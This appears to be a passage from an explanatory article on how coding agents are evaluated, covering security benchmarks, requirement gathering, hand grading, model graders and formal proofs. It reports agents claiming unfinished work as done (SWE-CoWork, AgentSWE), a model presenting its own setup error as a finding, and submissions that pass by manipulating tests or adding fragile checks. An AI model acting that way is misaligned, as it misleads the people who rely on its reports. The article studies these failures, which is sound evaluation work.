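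Software can measure some aspects of code quality without a reviewer. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extend their own code, and the benchmark measures how verbose the code is and how much its structure deteriorates, as well as whether it passes the tests. Quality problems accumulated as the agents extended their code. Scores like these are repeatable, but a short, tidy program can still ignore a project's conventions.

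### Working code with security holes

Functional tests mostly use inputs that ordinary users might send, whereas attackers look for inputs that nobody expected. Benchmarks for secure code therefore add security tests or try an actual exploit. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had agents add features to existing projects. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested whether six models would avoid particular vulnerabilities on 450 tasks. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined about 320 patches meant to fix vulnerabilities.

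| Study | Passed functional tests | Functional and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, best agent on functional tests | 57% | 12% | 79% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, most secure model | About 90% | 25% | About 72% |
| *Why LLMs Fail*, all patches | 35% | 25% | 29% |

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a similar result from SecureVibeBench, where the best of several agents wrote code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks. The rates for ordinary code may be quite different, because these benchmarks concentrate on situations where vulnerabilities are likely. But passing functional tests is still weak evidence that code is secure.

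*DualGauge* (2025) found that models often include defences that pass only some of the tests in a security suite. Agents rarely notice the gaps, because their own trial runs mostly uncover problems such as missing imports or a server that won't start.

An exploit test can also mislead when used alone. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a program whose way of storing login check results let attackers bypass authentication. A model's patch removed the password from the key for each stored result. This stopped the exploit but disrupted normal logins, which the functional tests caught. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes other ways to pass an exploit test without a proper repair, such as disabling the feature or blocking only the exact input the exploit uses.

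Functional tests may penalise cautious code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports one set of runs in which a model given security requirements along with its tasks failed six tasks that it had passed without them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task required. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret. The study was too small to show whether the requirements made the code better overall.

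In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, published by the password-manager company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities that became public between March and May 2026. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without introducing errors. Some added fragile checks that passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. This is a vendor's study of six deliberately complex cases, and models did much of the grading, so it is more useful for its examples than as an estimate of how often patches fail.

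### Finishing the whole job

A SWE-bench task comes with a written description, but an employee often has to find out what people want before writing any code. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Its 101 assignments are each set in a different real project. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. It has to collect requirements from an average of six colleagues, as well as from chats and documents. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code.

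Hidden tests grade the result. Of the 11 models in the study, these three did best:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass, so both columns come from tests. The low completion rates are therefore another example of how misleading the share of tests passed can be, not evidence that tests missed unfinished work. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap at Stripe, a payments company that tested agents on payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

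The agents had trouble collecting requirements. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure this weakness because they supply the requirements. But when the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving everything at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points and the number of completed assignments stayed the same. The agents also failed to implement requirements they knew about. Faulty tests may explain some of the failures too, since one unfair test is enough to fail a 3,000-line assignment.

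An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for tests. Of the 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents had to build other agents, also describes agents claiming to have finished work when their own records contradicted this.

These results come from a simulated company in which a language model played the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more or less helpful. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports a much higher completion rate in another simulation, made up of 56 nine-hour workdays. An agent solves a day only if it meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. Most of the work isn't programming, so this doesn't contradict SWE-CoWork, but it does show that 8% is not a general limit on what agents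 can finish.

### Grading work by hand

Much useful work has no single right answer for a test to check. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The score is the share of items met on a rubric listing what good work must do, and at 100% Epoch would be happy to hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

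In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and saved its results would have missed the mistake.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but when their work was graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

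Two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in ways that matter to an employer. It is less clear how far this applies to programming, because the tasks came from one organisation and many involved little code. Hong and colleagues found that the earlier models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. A score of 82% also does not mean that 82% of the work is done, since the remaining rubric items may be the hardest.

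### Choosing what to add to the tests

| Method | Cost | Consistency | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Little computing per program once they exist | Usually the same result every time | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Review by maintainers | Expert time for every patch | Reviewers often disagree | Personal taste and overlooked bugs |
| Rubric applied by people | Expert time to write it and to grade | Clearer standards, but still a matter of judgment | Missing items, or easy items that count as much as hard ones |
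| Grading by a model | Cheap to repeat | Depends on the model and its instructions | Plausible but wrong work, and bias towards the model's own |
| Machine-checked proof | Hard to write, easy to recheck | The same proof gets the same verdict | A specification that omits or misstates something |

Human reviewers can judge qualities that are hard to put into a test, but reviewing takes a long time. If each review takes half an hour, the 400 passing patches of one strong model on SWE-bench Verified would take 200 hours, and the next model would take as long again. A rubric may not save time, but it makes reviewers state what they are judging, so other people can see where they disagree.

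Because of the cost, many researchers use models as graders. RAND, an American research organisation, has tested five ways of setting them up, including giving the model a single rubric and splitting the criteria into separate questions. The grader in *SWE-Cycle* (2026) agreed with human labels in more than 95% of cases. Scores from examining the code were consistently lower than scores from running it, because some submissions passed by manipulating the tests.

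However, 95% agreement is less impressive when most submissions are bad. No model solved more than 14% of the benchmark's complete tasks. If 14 of 100 submissions are good, a grader that rejects everything will agree with people 86% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 95% of the time might accept all 14 good submissions and five bad ones, so about a quarter of the submissions it accepted would be bad.

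Models may also be poor judges of their own work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Mierczuk and colleagues saw systematic differences in how the two models they used graded their own patches, so they averaged both models' verdicts on every patch.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* suggests having a second model review the first one's code, because different models avoid different vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote secure code for the same 62 tasks, and the four other models together wrote secure code for 36 tasks that neither of those two had secured. This shows that models make different mistakes when writing code, but not whether one model would notice another's mistakes when reviewing it.

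### Proving that a program is correct

Tests only sample a program's behaviour, while a formal proof covers every input that the program's specification allows. The specification defines mathematically which inputs are valid and what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier checks every step of the proof.

To prove that the loop adds up the odd elements in even positions of a list, one could show that `total` is always the sum of those examined so far. This is true at the start, when the loop has examined nothing and `total` is 0. Each step keeps it true, because the loop moves to the next even position and adds the element there if it is odd. By the end, the loop has examined every even position, so the result is right for a list of any length. The same proof would fail for the nearly identical loop that skips position 0.

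But the verifier checks the program only against the specification. If the specification's author had counted positions from one instead of zero, the verifier would accept a program that returns 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1] instead of the correct 12, and the correct loop could not be proved.

Xie and colleagues found errors of this kind while building VeriContest, a benchmark in which models write specifications, Rust programs and proofs. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original specification did not rule out other negative numbers, so it accepted impossible answers such as [−9, −8].

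Researchers converted specifications into runnable programs and tested those programs on deliberately wrong answers. They found 60 incomplete specifications in a benchmark of 1,006 problems whose specifications experts had already reviewed. Even with proofs, tests remain useful for checking that a specification means what its author intended.

Models were also much worse at writing proofs than code. GPT-5.5, which wrote correct code for nearly all the problems, succeeded on 57.16% of specifications and 13.82% of proofs. It succeeded at all three for only 6.76% of the problems. A benchmark that counted only proved programs would therefore have failed GPT-5.5 on most of the problems for which it wrote correct code.

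A proof may also cover only some of what matters. For example, a proof that a program has no memory errors doesn't show that its answers are right. Proof works best for requirements that someone can state exactly, so it suits memory safety but helps little in judging whether code is readable.

### Why tests are still the usual basis

No alternative to tests is as repeatable at such a low cost. SWE-bench Verified's tests almost always gave the same result when Ding, Tong and colleagues repeated the grading, but METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously merged. The comparison isn't exact, because a project's standards can change and the reviewers lacked some of their usual automatic checks. Still, if a leaderboard relied on review alone, a model's rank could depend on who reviewed its code.

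When builders publish their tests, other people can also inspect them. Researchers found most of the false accepts and false rejects described earlier by reading the tests, running them on other programs and repairing them. A human reviewer can explain a decision, but nobody can rerun that reviewer's judgment on later models the way they can rerun tests.

Software can also check some of the qualities that functional tests miss. A known exploit can serve as a security test, and many projects already enforce their formatting rules automatically. For the rest, an evaluator could run tests on every patch and have people review a random sample of those that pass, with some human patches mixed in and all names removed. Reviewing a sample of 100 patches would take about 50 hours at half an hour each, and would give the acceptance rate to within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough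 to detect a problem as large as the one METR found, but not to rank two models of similar quality.
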